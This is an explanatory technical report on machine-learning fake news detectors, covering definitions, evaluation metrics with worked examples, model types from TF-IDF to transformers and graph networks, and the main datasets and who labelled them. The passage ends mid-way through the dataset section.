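# Machine-learning fake news detectors: what drives their performance and how reliable their reported accuracies are

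## What is a fake news detector, and what does its accuracy measure?

A fake news detector is a computer program that labels a news item, such as a headline, an article or a social media post, as fake or real. Nearly all detectors use machine learning, in which researchers collect items that people have labelled and an algorithm works out which patterns go with which label. Some detectors are short formulas applied to the words of a text. Others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, or large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can label items without being trained for this task.

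Research on fake news detectors grew quickly after the 2016 US presidential election, when fabricated stories on social media became a public worry. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *[SoK] The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety*, reviewed 270 well-cited papers on automated detection and saw a marked rise in work on articles and posts between 2016 and 2017. Automation is attractive because checking facts by hand takes far longer than a false story takes to spread. Among the reviewed papers that report performance, about 70% give an accuracy above 80% on at least one task, and some come close to 100%. The meaning of these accuracies depends on what the researchers counted as fake, what they gave the detector to label, and how they tested it.

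### What counts as fake news

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of fake news. *Fake news detection* (D'Ulizia et al., 2021), a survey of 27 datasets, starts from a widely adopted 2017 definition, "a news article that is intentionally and verifiably false", and then lists broader ones. The European Commission's definition covers all false, inaccurate or misleading information that someone puts out to deliberately cause public harm or to make money. *Combating Fake News* (2019) counts any article or message that carries false information through the media, whatever the motive. *The science of fake news* (Lazer, Baum et al., 2018) defines it as fabricated material that looks like a news organisation's output but lacks the editorial process and intent behind real reporting.

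Misinformation usually means false or misleading information of any kind, and disinformation means misinformation spread knowingly, to deceive or do harm. Some writers, though, reserve "misinformation" for honest mistakes. *Defining Misinformation and Related Terms in Health-Related Literature* (El Mikati, Hoteit and colleagues, 2023) collected 20 definitions of misinformation from systematic reviews and found that seven called it unintentional and five called it intentional. A rumour is an unverified claim in circulation, so it may turn out to be true, whereas fake news is false by definition, as *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) points out.

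Satire is hard to classify because it presents invented events as news, but does so to amuse or ridicule. *Combating Fake News* excludes it unless it could mislead readers, while Xiao and Mayer count it as misinformation even when it is transparently false. *Mining Disinformation and Fake News* (2020) gives an example of how the same satirical article can change category if someone shares it out of context to fool people.

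Many of these definitions include intent, which is hard to record in a dataset. El Mikati and colleagues note that a researcher would have to trace a false statement to its originator and work out that person's purpose, which is impossible for much of what circulates. In practice, studies tend to ignore intent. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) finds that work on language processing often overlooks the distinction between misinformation and disinformation, and *Multimodal analysis of disinformation and misinformation* found that 33 articles, more than half of those it reviewed, never defined misinformation. What the definitions have in common is false or misleading content presented as news, and the compilers of each dataset decide the rest. A detector's accuracy is therefore how often it agrees with the labels those compilers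 chose.

### What the detector has to label

Xiao and Mayer sorted their 270 papers by what each detector labels. News articles and social media posts each account for about 24% of the papers, single claims and user accounts for about 15% each, and whole websites for 2%.

A claim is a single statement, often one sentence, which is too short for its writing style to reveal much. Detectors at this level therefore more often compare the claim with an outside reference. *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) treats this as a separate task called fact verification, which means deciding whether a claim is correct from explicit evidence, such as Wikipedia articles or research papers. An article has hundreds of words, enough for a program to pick up vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. But it also contains many claims, and one false sentence among thirty true ones may make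 the whole article misleading.

Rating a publisher means rating a website on its general record. Lazer and colleagues recommend this for measuring how common fake news is, partly because researchers then don't have to settle the truth of every story. It is less precise for any single story, since unreliable sites also publish true reports and reputable ones make mistakes. Researchers can still easily conflate rating publishers with judging individual stories. In Xiao and Mayer's review, every paper on rating websites gave being able to quickly infer an article's reliability from its source as a main motive.

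*A review of fake news detection approaches* (Hamed, Ab Aziz and Yaakub, 2023) lists re-shares, comments, likes, follower relations and the posting account's history among the signals that detectors use on social networks. These signals take time to build up. A detector that needs to see a post's first thousand re-shares cannot prevent them, so its accuracy is not comparable with that of a detector that classifies a post as soon as it appears.

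### How researchers train and test a detector

Most detectors use supervised learning, which means they learn from examples with known answers, in this case items labelled fake or real. A program turns each item into a list of numbers, called its features. In the simplest scheme, each number is how often a certain word occurs in the text.

Next comes fitting. In logistic regression, one of the plainest methods, every feature x has a weight w, and the detector computes a score between 0 and 1:

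score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The constant b shifts all scores up or down. The fitting algorithm adjusts the weights and b step by step so that scores for the fake examples move towards 1 and scores for the real ones towards 0. A word common in the fake examples and rare in the real ones gets a positive weight, whatever the reason for the difference. Neural networks replace the single sum with many layers of sums, but they are fitted on the same principle.

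To turn the score into a verdict, researchers set a decision threshold, often 0.5, and the detector labels everything that scores above it as fake. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed fakes.

Finally, researchers test the detector on a held-out test set, a part of the dataset that they set aside before training. A detector could in principle memorise its training examples, so its score on those would be poor evidence of how well it classifies new ones. A typical division is 70% of the dataset for training, 10% for validation (choosing between versions of the detector, or adjusting the threshold) and 20% for the test, which researchers should use only once, at the end.

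The accuracy measured on a single train-test split depends partly on which articles end up in the test set. K-fold cross-validation reduces this effect by dividing the dataset into K equal parts, training the detector on all but one, testing it on the remaining part, and repeating until each part has been used for testing. The reported accuracy is the average over all rounds. With 1,000 articles and K = 5, each of the five rounds uses 800 articles for training and 200 for testing. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (2024) found that about 28% of the studies it covered used K-fold cross-validation. At least one study did not state how it had divided its data.

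Both procedures assume that the dataset is representative of the news the detector will later classify. Hoy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, identifies this assumption as a main weakness of evaluation in the field. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, distinguishes the probability of a wrong label on an item drawn from the dataset and the same probability for an item drawn from the news stream where someone uses the detector. A held-out test estimates the dataset's error rate, which is a good estimate of the error rate in use only if the dataset closely resembles that stream. More folds do not help, because every fold comes from the same dataset. If all the real articles in a dataset came from one news agency, so did all the real articles in every test fold.

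### The metrics

When "fake" is the class to detect, every tested item falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a fake item that the detector flags, a false negative (FN) is a fake item that it misses, a false positive (FP) is a real item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a real item that it does not flag.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 articles, 500 of them fake. The detector correctly flags 450 of the fakes and wrongly flags 30 real articles. That gives 450 true positives (TP), 50 false negatives (FN), 30 false positives (FP) and 470 true negatives (TN).

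| Metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all labels that are right | (TP + TN) / all items | 920 / 1,000 = 92% |
| Precision: share of flagged items that are fake | TP / (TP + FP) | 450 / 480 = 93.75% |
| Recall: share of fake items that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.918 |

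F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to get a high F1. A detector that flagged everything in this test set would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667.

All four numbers were calculated at one threshold. If the researchers set a stricter threshold and the detector catches 400 fakes with only 10 false alarms, precision rises to 97.6%, recall drops to 80% and accuracy falls to 89%. Whether the detector is now worse depends on whether a false alarm, which may suppress a legitimate article, does more harm than a miss, which lets a false one through, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

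Two other metrics look at the ranking of items by score and need no threshold. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one:

AUC = (number of fake–real pairs in which the fake item scores higher) / (number of all fake–real pairs)

Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. Average precision goes down the ranking from the highest score and adds up the precision at each point where another fake item appears, weighted by the gain in recall:

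AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall that result from flagging the top k items.

Suppose a detector scores six articles that, from highest score to lowest, are actually fake, real, fake, real, real and real. The two fake and four real articles form eight fake-real pairs, and the fake article scores higher in seven of them, so AUC is 0.875. The fakes rank first and third, where precision is 1 and 2/3. Each accounts for half of the recall, so average precision is 0.833. If 94 more real articles are added, all scoring below both fakes, AUC rises to 195/196, or 0.995, because the fake article scores higher in every new pair, while average precision stays at 0.833. This is why Verma prefers average precision when fake items are rare.

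### The score for always answering "real"

If nine articles in ten are real, a program that labels every article "real" without reading any is right 90% of the time and catches no fake news. Its accuracy equals the share of the larger class, which is called the majority-class baseline. A detector has to beat this baseline for its accuracy to mean anything. The 92% in the worked example was 42 points above a baseline of 50%, but on a test set that is nine-tenths real, it would be two points above the baseline.

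F1 gives some protection against a misleading accuracy, but only if the reader knows how it was computed, because the same output can have different F1 scores. For the program that always answers "real", F1 on the fake class is 0. Hoy notes, however, that studies in this field typically treat real news as the positive class, which gives the program a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.947. Other studies report the macro-average, the unweighted mean of the scores for the two classes, as *ArabFake* (2026) does for all its metrics. The program's macro F1 is 0.474.

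Hoy adds that the vast majority of published studies use balanced datasets, about half fake and half real. This removes the problem within the study but not outside it, where real items usually far outnumber fake ones and the same detector's precision also drops.

### Truth outside the text

Most detectors in this literature that classify articles use the text, but whether a story is true usually depends on facts outside the text. Xiao and Mayer took genuine articles from Reuters and *The New York Times* and altered names, verbs and figures in half of them without changing the style. One altered article reported that Chinese factory activity had expanded in May, when the original reported that it had contracted. A reader cannot tell from the wording which version is right and has to look up the statistic. The article detector they tested labelled about half of the collection correctly, about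 as many as guessing would.

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) examines the same difficulty in the datasets. Eight experts and one AI system marked whether each claim in samples from 29 datasets contained enough information to settle its truth. All nine judged that at least half of the claims could not be validly assessed without searching for evidence. Some claims could not be checked even with a search. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" can't be checked without knowing which senator. Longer passages did better because they supply more context, but context mostly helps to establish what a text asserts, and the assertion still needs checking.

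Hoy cites work by Snijders and colleagues in which readers who judged articles by their content, with no outside help, were right about 64% of the time. Papers on text-only detectors regularly report 99% accuracy, especially on ISOT, a popular collection of some 45,000 articles. Either judging truth from wording is much easier for software than the task suggests, or those detectors rely on some other feature of the articles that correlates with the labels.

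## What information do detectors use, and how do they reach a verdict?

Some fake news detectors use only the words of an article, while others also use the record of who shared it or the photograph published with it. Except for large language models and systems that retrieve evidence, detectors judge a story by features that tend to accompany falsehood, without comparing it with the facts. This assumes that fake and real news differ in these features and will still differ in news published after the training data was collected.

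Most studies use text. In Hoy's review of studies from 2016 to 2023, 205 studies represented articles by their words and 38 by measures of writing style, while far fewer used information from social networks. Hoy says this is partly because most datasets contain little besides text and social media companies have been restricting researchers' access to other data.

### Word counts and a weighted sum

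The simplest detectors that researchers still use add up weighted counts of the words that occurred in the training articles. Raw counts work badly, because "the" and "of" would swamp everything else. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying a word's count in the article by a factor that shrinks as the word gets more common across the dataset:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t), where idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

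Here tf(t, d) is the count of word t in article d, N is the number of training articles, and df(t) is the number of those that contain t. According to *Feature extraction*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, adding 1 to the numerator and denominator has the same effect as adding an article that contains every word once, which prevents division by zero. The final + 1 keeps the weight of a word that occurs in every article from being zero.

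In a collection of N = 1,000 articles, a word found in 9 articles gets a weight of ln(1,001/10) + 1 = 5.61, and a word found in 900 gets ln(1,001/901) + 1 = 1.11. One use of the rare word therefore counts about as much as five uses of the common one.

Suppose an article contains only the common word "said", used five times, and the rare word "shocking", used once. Verma replaces the raw count with 1 + ln(tf), so that each repetition adds less than the last. Five uses of "said" then count as 2.61, which gives 2.61 × 1.11 = 2.88 for "said" and 5.61 for "shocking". The program divides both by the length of the vector, √(2.88² + 5.61²) = 6.30, so that long articles do not get larger numbers just for being long. This turns the article into the pair (0.46, 0.89).

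Logistic regression turns this pair into a probability. Say that fitting has produced a weight of −2 for "said", +3 for "shocking" and a constant of −0.5. Then

z = −2 × 0.46 + 3 × 0.89 − 0.5 = 1.25, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.25)) = 0.78

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels the article fake. If an editor replaces "shocking" with a word that never occurred in the training articles, the program ignores the new word and only "said" remains. Its value after rescaling is 1, so z falls to −2.5 and the score to 0.08. The detector now labels the article real, although its claims have not changed.

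The algorithm sets the weights by penalizing bad predictions and making the total penalty as small as possible. A training article with z = 1.25 adds ln(1 + e^(−1.25)) = 0.25 to the total if its label is fake, and ln(1 + e^(1.25)) = 1.50 if its label is real. The total also includes a penalty for large weights, so that the detector does not rely too heavily on a few words. Anyone can then read the weights. In Verma's detector, the words weighted most strongly towards "real" include "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays, and those weighted most strongly towards "fake" include "video", "featured" and "getty", from the credit line of a photo agency. These words reflect the habits of newswires and websites, not whether a story is true.

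A detector that counts words works only if fake and real news use different vocabularies and keep doing so. It also discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" become identical. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well as single ones recovers some of the order, but not much of the meaning. *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes pairs of celebrity stories in which the fake headline reported that an actress had a fight with her husband and the legitimate one reported that she did not. The two headlines have nearly the same word counts, and the difference may shrink further if "uninformative" words are deleted, since lists of such words often include "not".

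Like logistic regression, a support vector machine computes a weighted sum, but it places the boundary between the classes to leave the widest possible gap. Training articles far from the boundary don't affect its position. Naive Bayes compares how often each word occurs in the two classes. If "video" makes up 0.3% of the words in the fake training articles and 0.05% in the real ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds of "fake" by six. The method is called naive because it treats words as independent, so "featured image" counts as two separate pieces of evidence even if "image" nearly always follows "featured". A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a chain of tests such as "does 'said' occur more than twice?". The algorithm fits each tree to a different random sample of the data, and the trees vote on the verdict.

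### Measuring how a text is written

Vocabulary goes out of date as the subjects and names in the news change, so some researchers measure how an article is written instead of which words it contains. *Fake News Early Detection*, a 2019 paper on classifying articles before they spread, bases this approach on the Undeutsch hypothesis, which comes from the psychology of testimony and holds that accounts of real events differ in content and quality from invented ones. The paper concedes that most such theories were about deception or clickbait in general, not fake news. The hypothesis also applies only loosely to news, since a reporter who summarises a press release is not recalling an experience either.

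In *Fake News Theories*, Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026) argue that real news is written more to inform people, while fake news is written mainly to attract attention and persuade. They use theories of persuasion to predict that fake news will use more intense and more certain language, express more negative emotion, cite less evidence, repeat its claims more often, and have headlines that leave the reader curious.

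Cao and colleagues turn such predictions into numbers. For certainty, they use a dictionary called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which sorts words into psychological categories, and check whether an article has more words of certainty than of doubt. For emotion, they use a program called VADER, which combines the positive or negative ratings of individual words into a score from −1 to +1. For evidence, they count links, quotations, dates and phrases such as "according to" per thousand words, and calculate the share of links that lead to traditionally trusted domains such as .gov.

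Some of these measures capture the idea better than others. The logical consistency score is the share of neighbouring sentence pairs in which a language model classifies one sentence as following from the other. But most sentences in a good news report add new information, and the score treats unrelated sentences the same as contradictory ones.

Readability formulas are older and simpler. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of US schooling a text demands:

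grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid readability formula gives an article with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word a score of 9.9, or roughly tenth grade. An article with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 5.6. Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, combine three readability formulas with the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree, counts of punctuation and parts of speech, and the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). Pérez-Rosas and colleagues add eleven kinds of punctuation mark and the grammatical rules that a parser finds in each sentence. Both studies put the resulting numbers into a support vector machine, a kind of classifier that is also used with word counts.

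Researchers disagree about whether the assumption behind these features holds. Horne and Adalı found that fake articles were shorter and more repetitive than real ones, with longer titles that contained more proper nouns. But their samples were small (35 fake and 36 real stories in one dataset, 75 of each in another), and the fake stories came from known fake news sites. The difference in repetition is also hard to interpret, because the type-token ratio used to measure it drops as any text gets longer. *A Machine Learning Analysis of the Features in Deceptive and Credible News* (2019) found that fake articles used 40% more adverbs but did not differ significantly in sentiment, word length or sentence length, which contradicts the common view that fake news is more emotional and simpler.

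Writers can also imitate style. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues paid people online to write fake versions of real news excerpts in a journalistic style, and found that they imitated it well. Some of what looks like the style of fake news may be the style of particular websites. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) therefore drops every feature found in fewer than 10% of articles, because most of the rare word and letter sequences in its data belonged to a single publisher. The paper accepts that its detector may score lower in exchange for a more meaningful test.

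### Word vectors with convolutional and recurrent networks

Detectors that only count words treat "vaccine" and "jab" as unrelated. Embeddings address this by representing each word as a list of, say, 300 numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. Word2Vec, the best-known early method, begins with random lists and goes through a large collection of text. At each position, a small neural network predicts the word from those around it, and the algorithm adjusts the lists slightly to make the correct word more probable. Because "vaccine" and "jab" appear near the same words, their lists become similar. Researchers usually download ready-made embeddings, which were trained on far more text than any fake news dataset contains. Of the studies in Hoy's review, 22 used Word2Vec and 39 used GloVe, a similar method.

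An article of 400 words is now a table with 400 rows and 300 columns, which the detector must condense. One option is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the text. A filter that covers three words has 900 weights. At each position, the network multiplies these weights by the 900 numbers that represent the three words, adds the products, and sets a negative result to zero. A seven-word headline has five such positions, which might give 0, 0.1, 2.4, 0 and 0.6. The network keeps only the largest value, 2.4, which indicates that the filter's pattern occurred somewhere in the headline. A hundred filters give a hundred such values, and a final layer, which works like logistic regression, turns them into a score. Fitting sets the weights of the filters and the final layer together, so nobody has to specify in advance which phrases matter.

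A recurrent network instead processes the words in order and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one. In a plain recurrent network, the effect of early words fades quickly, which is a problem for articles of several hundred words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control how much of the state survives each step:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ

Here cₜ is the state after word t, c̃ₜ is the new information from that word, and the gates fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous output. If fₜ stays at 0.9, 35% of an early word's contribution remains after ten more words; at 0.99, 90% remains, so the network can carry a name or a negation from the opening sentence to the end. Hoy found LSTMs about as common in the literature as logistic regression, though researchers mostly used LSTMs in new, more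 complex systems, whereas they mostly used logistic regression as a baseline.

Like the word counters, these networks assume that fake and real news are worded differently, but they don't need the identical word to find a match. They also need embeddings that cover the news in question. Vectors made before 2020 have no entry for "COVID-19". And because each word has a single fixed vector, "bank" has the same one in a story about loans and in a story about a flooded river.

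### Transformers and fine-tuning

Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and later behind large language models, compute a word's numbers afresh in every sentence. The central operation is called attention. For each word, the network derives three lists of numbers from its embedding: a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it multiplies that word's query with the key of every word in the text, turns the results into percentages that add up to 100, and takes the average of the values in those proportions:

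new vector of word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × valueⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sᵢₖ)

The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by a constant. If the scores for "bank" in the phrase "muddy river bank" are 0 with "muddy", 2 with "river" and 1 with itself, the percentages are 9%, 67% and 24%, so two-thirds of the new vector for "bank" comes from "river". The new vector would be different in "savings bank". BERT repeats this operation over many layers, each starting from the output of the one before.

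The weights come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, the network fills in hidden words in a huge collection of text and judges whether one sentence follows another. This requires no labels and teaches the network a great deal about how language works. In fine-tuning, researchers add an output layer with a score for "fake" and continue training on labelled news. *A Large Language Model LLM Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2026) calls this adaptation simple because the output layer is the only new part.

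Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT with six layers and about 66 million weights. The model went through the 27,177 training articles twice in batches of 16, and its weights were updated about 3,400 times. The step size was small, rising over the first tenth of training to a peak of 0.00002, so that the labelled news would adjust the pre-trained weights without erasing what they already encoded. After each pass, Verma tested the model on the validation set and kept the better version.

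The model processed at most the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an article, while the average article had 415 words, so a false claim after the cut-off had no effect on the score. Doubling the limit made almost no difference on Verma's dataset, which suggests that the opening of an article was enough to tell the two classes apart.

A transformer uses word order and context, so it can distinguish a headline saying that a couple had a fight from one saying that they did not. But it cannot check whether they fought. If the labels in the training data correlate with a writing style, a fine-tuned transformer can learn that style, just as simpler models do.

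### Who published the story and how it spread

Some of the information detectors use comes from a story's surroundings, such as its publisher, rather than its wording. Reis, Correia and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fake News Detection*, computed 172 features for stories about the 2016 US election, including the location of the website's server and how closely its address resembled that of a well-known newspaper. Some unreliable sites pick a lookalike address, such as abcnews.com.co, one of the fake news sites in Horne and Adalı's data.

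Other features concern the people who post and share. Hamed and colleagues list an account's number of followers, its ratio of friends to followers and its reputation. Reis and colleagues also counted Facebook comments in nine windows after publication, from the first 15 minutes to the first 24 hours, and calculated the commenting rate in each. An algorithm can treat these features as columns in the table, next to the text features. Reis and colleagues used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

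Graph neural networks can use the record of who shared a story from whom, which tables of counts leave out. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, distinguish graphs of factual knowledge, graphs of how a story spreads, and mixed graphs in which articles, users and posts are different kinds of node. Donabauer and Kruschwitz (2022), in *Exploring Fake News Detection with Heterogeneous Social Media Context Graphs*, build a mixed graph around each article and classify the graph as a whole.

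The computation is called message passing. Every node, such as an account that shared the story, begins with a list of numbers, and in each step it combines its own list with those of its neighbours. One common form is

new hᵥ = W₁ × hᵥ + W₂ × (average of h over the neighbours of v)

where fitting sets the weights W₁ and W₂. In practice h is a long list and W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers, but a single number per node is enough to show the principle. Let h be 1 for an account less than a month old and 0 for an older one, with W₁ = 0.6 and W₂ = 0.4.

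An old account, P, posts a story. B, a new account, shares it from P, and so does C, an old one. D, another new account, shares it from B. One step of message passing gives:

| Account | Start | Neighbours | Calculation | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | B, C | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (1 + 0)/2 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | P, D | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0 + 1)/2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | P | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 | 0 |
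| D | 1 | B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 | 1.0 |

The average over the four nodes is 0.5, which summarizes the whole cascade. If D shares directly from P instead of from B, the same four accounts still average 0.5 before the step. After the step, P has 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27, B and D have 0.6 each and C has 0, so the average is 0.37. The average is lower because the two new accounts are no longer next to each other. With an output layer of z = 8 × average − 3.5, the first cascade scores 0.62 and the second 0.36, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the first counts as fake. A second step would bring in information from accounts two shares away.

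Detectors that use accounts and shares work only if fake stories travel through different accounts, or along different paths, than real ones. Cao and colleagues list homophily, the tendency of similar people and sources to link to each other, as one theoretical reason for such a difference. It would make fake stories cluster around accounts and sites that have spread them before. These detectors also need access to the accounts and shares, and platforms change both their rules and their users' habits. According to Hamed and colleagues, some experiments found that user and network features were not enough to detect rumours.

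The most serious limitation is that the cascade consists of P alone at the moment of publication. P has no neighbours to average over, so every story from an old account gets the same value. Yet *Modelling Social Context for Fake News Detection* (2022), which proposes a model that combines propagation and content, notes that detection does the most good early in a story's spread.

Researchers can easily overlook this conflict because they usually collect cascades long after the event, when every tree of shares is complete. A detector tested on complete trees uses information that nobody would have had in time. A fairer test gives the detector only the part of each tree that existed at a fixed age, such as one hour. The problem affects account features less, because an account's age, followers and past posts are on record before it shares anything. Another remedy is to combine the graph with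 the text, which is available from the start. Albtoush, Gan and Alrababa (2025), in a review of fake news detection with attention to Arabic, describe an early-detection system that pairs a graph neural network with BERT.

### Text combined with images

Social media posts often include pictures, and Hamed and colleagues describe three ways of misleading people with them. In image manipulation, someone alters the picture. In image mismatch, the picture does not fit the text. In image mixing, a picture of a past event illustrates a current one.

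The usual design processes text and picture separately and then joins the results. A convolutional network already trained on millions of photographs, such as ResNet, turns the picture into a list of numbers by sliding filters over its pixels, much as the text version slides them over words. BERT turns the text into another list. In standard versions of these models, ResNet's list has 2,048 numbers and BERT's has 768. The detector joins the lists end to end, and an output layer converts the resulting 2,816 numbers into a score. Hoy found ten studies that combined pictures with contextual embeddings such as BERT's, and seven that combined them with fixed embeddings such as Word2Vec.

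Because joining the lists does not show whether picture and text belong together, some systems map both to vectors in a common space and compare the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If a caption about a flood has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the photograph has (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.96. A concert photograph with the vector (−0.6, 0.8) gives 0. Low similarity suggests a mismatch, although many honest articles carry a stock photo or a portrait that has little to do with the text.

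Manipulating a picture leaves traces in its file. Error level analysis resaves the picture at a known compression level and identifies areas that change more than the rest, which may have been pasted in. Hamed and colleagues also describe a network that finds the edges of inserted areas and another that uses the camera data stored with a photograph to check whether all its parts came from the same source.

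Image mixing defeats both approaches. A genuine photograph of a 2012 flood above a caption about today's flood is unaltered and fits the text. Its date would reveal the mismatch, but the picture itself may not show it. Jin and colleagues, as reported by Hamed and colleagues, found a statistical clue in how posts reuse images. Posts about an invented event tend to recycle a few images, whereas posts about a real event contain many different ones. But counting images requires many posts, so this clue, too, becomes available only after the story has spread.

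### Cost, timing and data

Verma timed two of these approaches on the same laptop and the same articles. Converting 27,177 articles to TF-IDF took about 12 seconds and fitting a logistic regression took less than half a second, both without a graphics processor. Fine-tuning DistilBERT took about six minutes with a graphics processor. The word-count detector occupied about 2 megabytes and handled 3,002 articles a second, partly because an average article contained only 190 of the 50,000 words and word pairs in the vocabulary and the program can skip the rest.

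| Approach | Computing cost | Earliest verdict | What the training data must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts and a linear classifier | Seconds, on an ordinary processor | At publication | Labelled texts; hundreds can be enough to start |
| Style features | Low, but higher if a parser or language model does the measuring | At publication | Labelled texts long enough to show a style |
| Fixed embeddings with a convolutional or recurrent network | Moderate; a graphics processor helps | At publication | Usually thousands of labelled texts, plus ready-made embeddings |
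| Fine-tuned transformer | Minutes to hours on a graphics processor | At publication | Labelled texts, plus a pre-trained model |
| Social context and graphs | Moderate to compute, but expensive to collect | Minutes to days later, except for account and publisher features | Labelled stories with their accounts, comments and shares |
| Text combined with images | High, since two networks process every item | At publication, unless it compares images across posts | Labelled posts that include pictures |

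The main reason to use text is that a detector can judge an article as soon as it is published, while the simplest methods are attractive mainly because they take little computing power to train. Pre-trained models need fewer labeled examples because they already encode much about language before fine-tuning. A graph network lacks this advantage unless its text component is pre-trained, and each example also requires platform records that may disappear when users delete their posts.

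Older methods are still in use. Verma's 2026 audit relies on TF-IDF and linear classifiers because their weights can be inspected, and Cao and colleagues use style features in the same year so that people can see why a detector flagged an article. Fixed embeddings have become less common relative to transformer-based ones, which entered the fake news literature in 2020 and were about as common as fixed embeddings in Hoy's review by 2022 and 2023. BERT is also still used. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses FakeBERT, which passes BERT's output through convolutional layers, to estimate what fraction of Reddit posts each week was fake.

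Some older designs also use newer models. In Cao and colleagues' system, one large language model detects whether an article appeals to scarcity and another counts how often it repeats each claim. Their outputs become two numerical features, which a conventional classifier weighs along with the article's other features.

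## Which datasets are detectors trained on, and who decided what counts as fake?

Most researchers use a public dataset rather than labeling news themselves, so they rely on someone else's decisions about which items are fake. In Hoy's review of 293 studies, the 15 most popular datasets account for 70% of all dataset use. The most popular, the PolitiFact half of FakeNewsNet, is used in 11% of the studies.

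Some compilers of these datasets copied the verdicts that fact-checkers had published on individual items, mainly from the US websites PolitiFact, which covers politics, Snopes, which covers rumours and urban legends, and GossipCop, which covered celebrity news. Others labelled every article according to the reputation of the outlet that published it. The rest relied on crowdsourcing or an automatic rule.

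| Dataset | Size | Period and language | Unit | Who decided what is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 12,836 | Mostly 2007–2016, English | Claim | PolitiFact editors |
| ISOT | 44,898 | Mostly 2016–2017, English | Article | Outlet: Reuters is real, flagged sites are fake |
| Kaggle "Fake News" | 20,800 | Around the 2016 US election, English | Article | Not stated |
| Kaggle "Getting Real About Fake News" | 12,999, all fake | 30 days around the 2016 US election, mostly English | Article | Outlet: a browser extension's list of sites |
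| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact half | 1,056 | Up to 2018, English | Article and its tweets | PolitiFact |
| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop half | 22,140 | Up to 2018, English | Article and its tweets | GossipCop for fake, outlet for real |
| Twitter15 and Twitter16 | 842 and 992 events in the collections behind them | Up to 2015, English | Event and its tweets | Rumour-tracking sites such as Snopes |
| PHEME | 330 rumour threads | Nine news events, 2014–2015, mostly English | Twitter thread | Journalists on the research team |
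| Weibo | 4,664 events | Up to 2016, Chinese | Event and its posts | Users' reports and volunteer checkers |
| FA-KES | 804 | 2011–2018, English | Article | Match with a casualty database |
| Fakeddit | 1,063,106 | 2008–2019, English | Reddit post | Theme of the forum |
| NELA-GT-2018 | 713,534 | February to November 2018, English | Article | Outlet: up to eight rating sites |

### Fact-checkers' verdicts on single items

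Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built the LIAR dataset from statements, averaging 18 words, that PolitiFact had collected from speeches, interviews, advertisements and social media. A PolitiFact editor had graded each one as true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false or "pants on fire", and had written a justification. One "pants on fire" statement came from a satirical website, but PolitiFact rated it as a falsehood because more than 115,000 people had shared it as news.

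Most detectors need two classes, so researchers who use LIAR have to decide where to put its middle grades. Thibault and colleagues converted the labels of 36 claim datasets to a common scheme, counting "mostly true" as true and "mostly false" as false, and keeping a separate class for mixed claims. Studies that split LIAR at different grades use different definitions of fake news, even though they all report results "on LIAR".

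*FakeNewsNet* labels a whole article with the verdict on a claim. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) followed PolitiFact's links to the pages that carried the checked stories and collected the tweets that spread them. If a page had disappeared, their program looked for an archived copy or ran a Google search and took the most closely related article.

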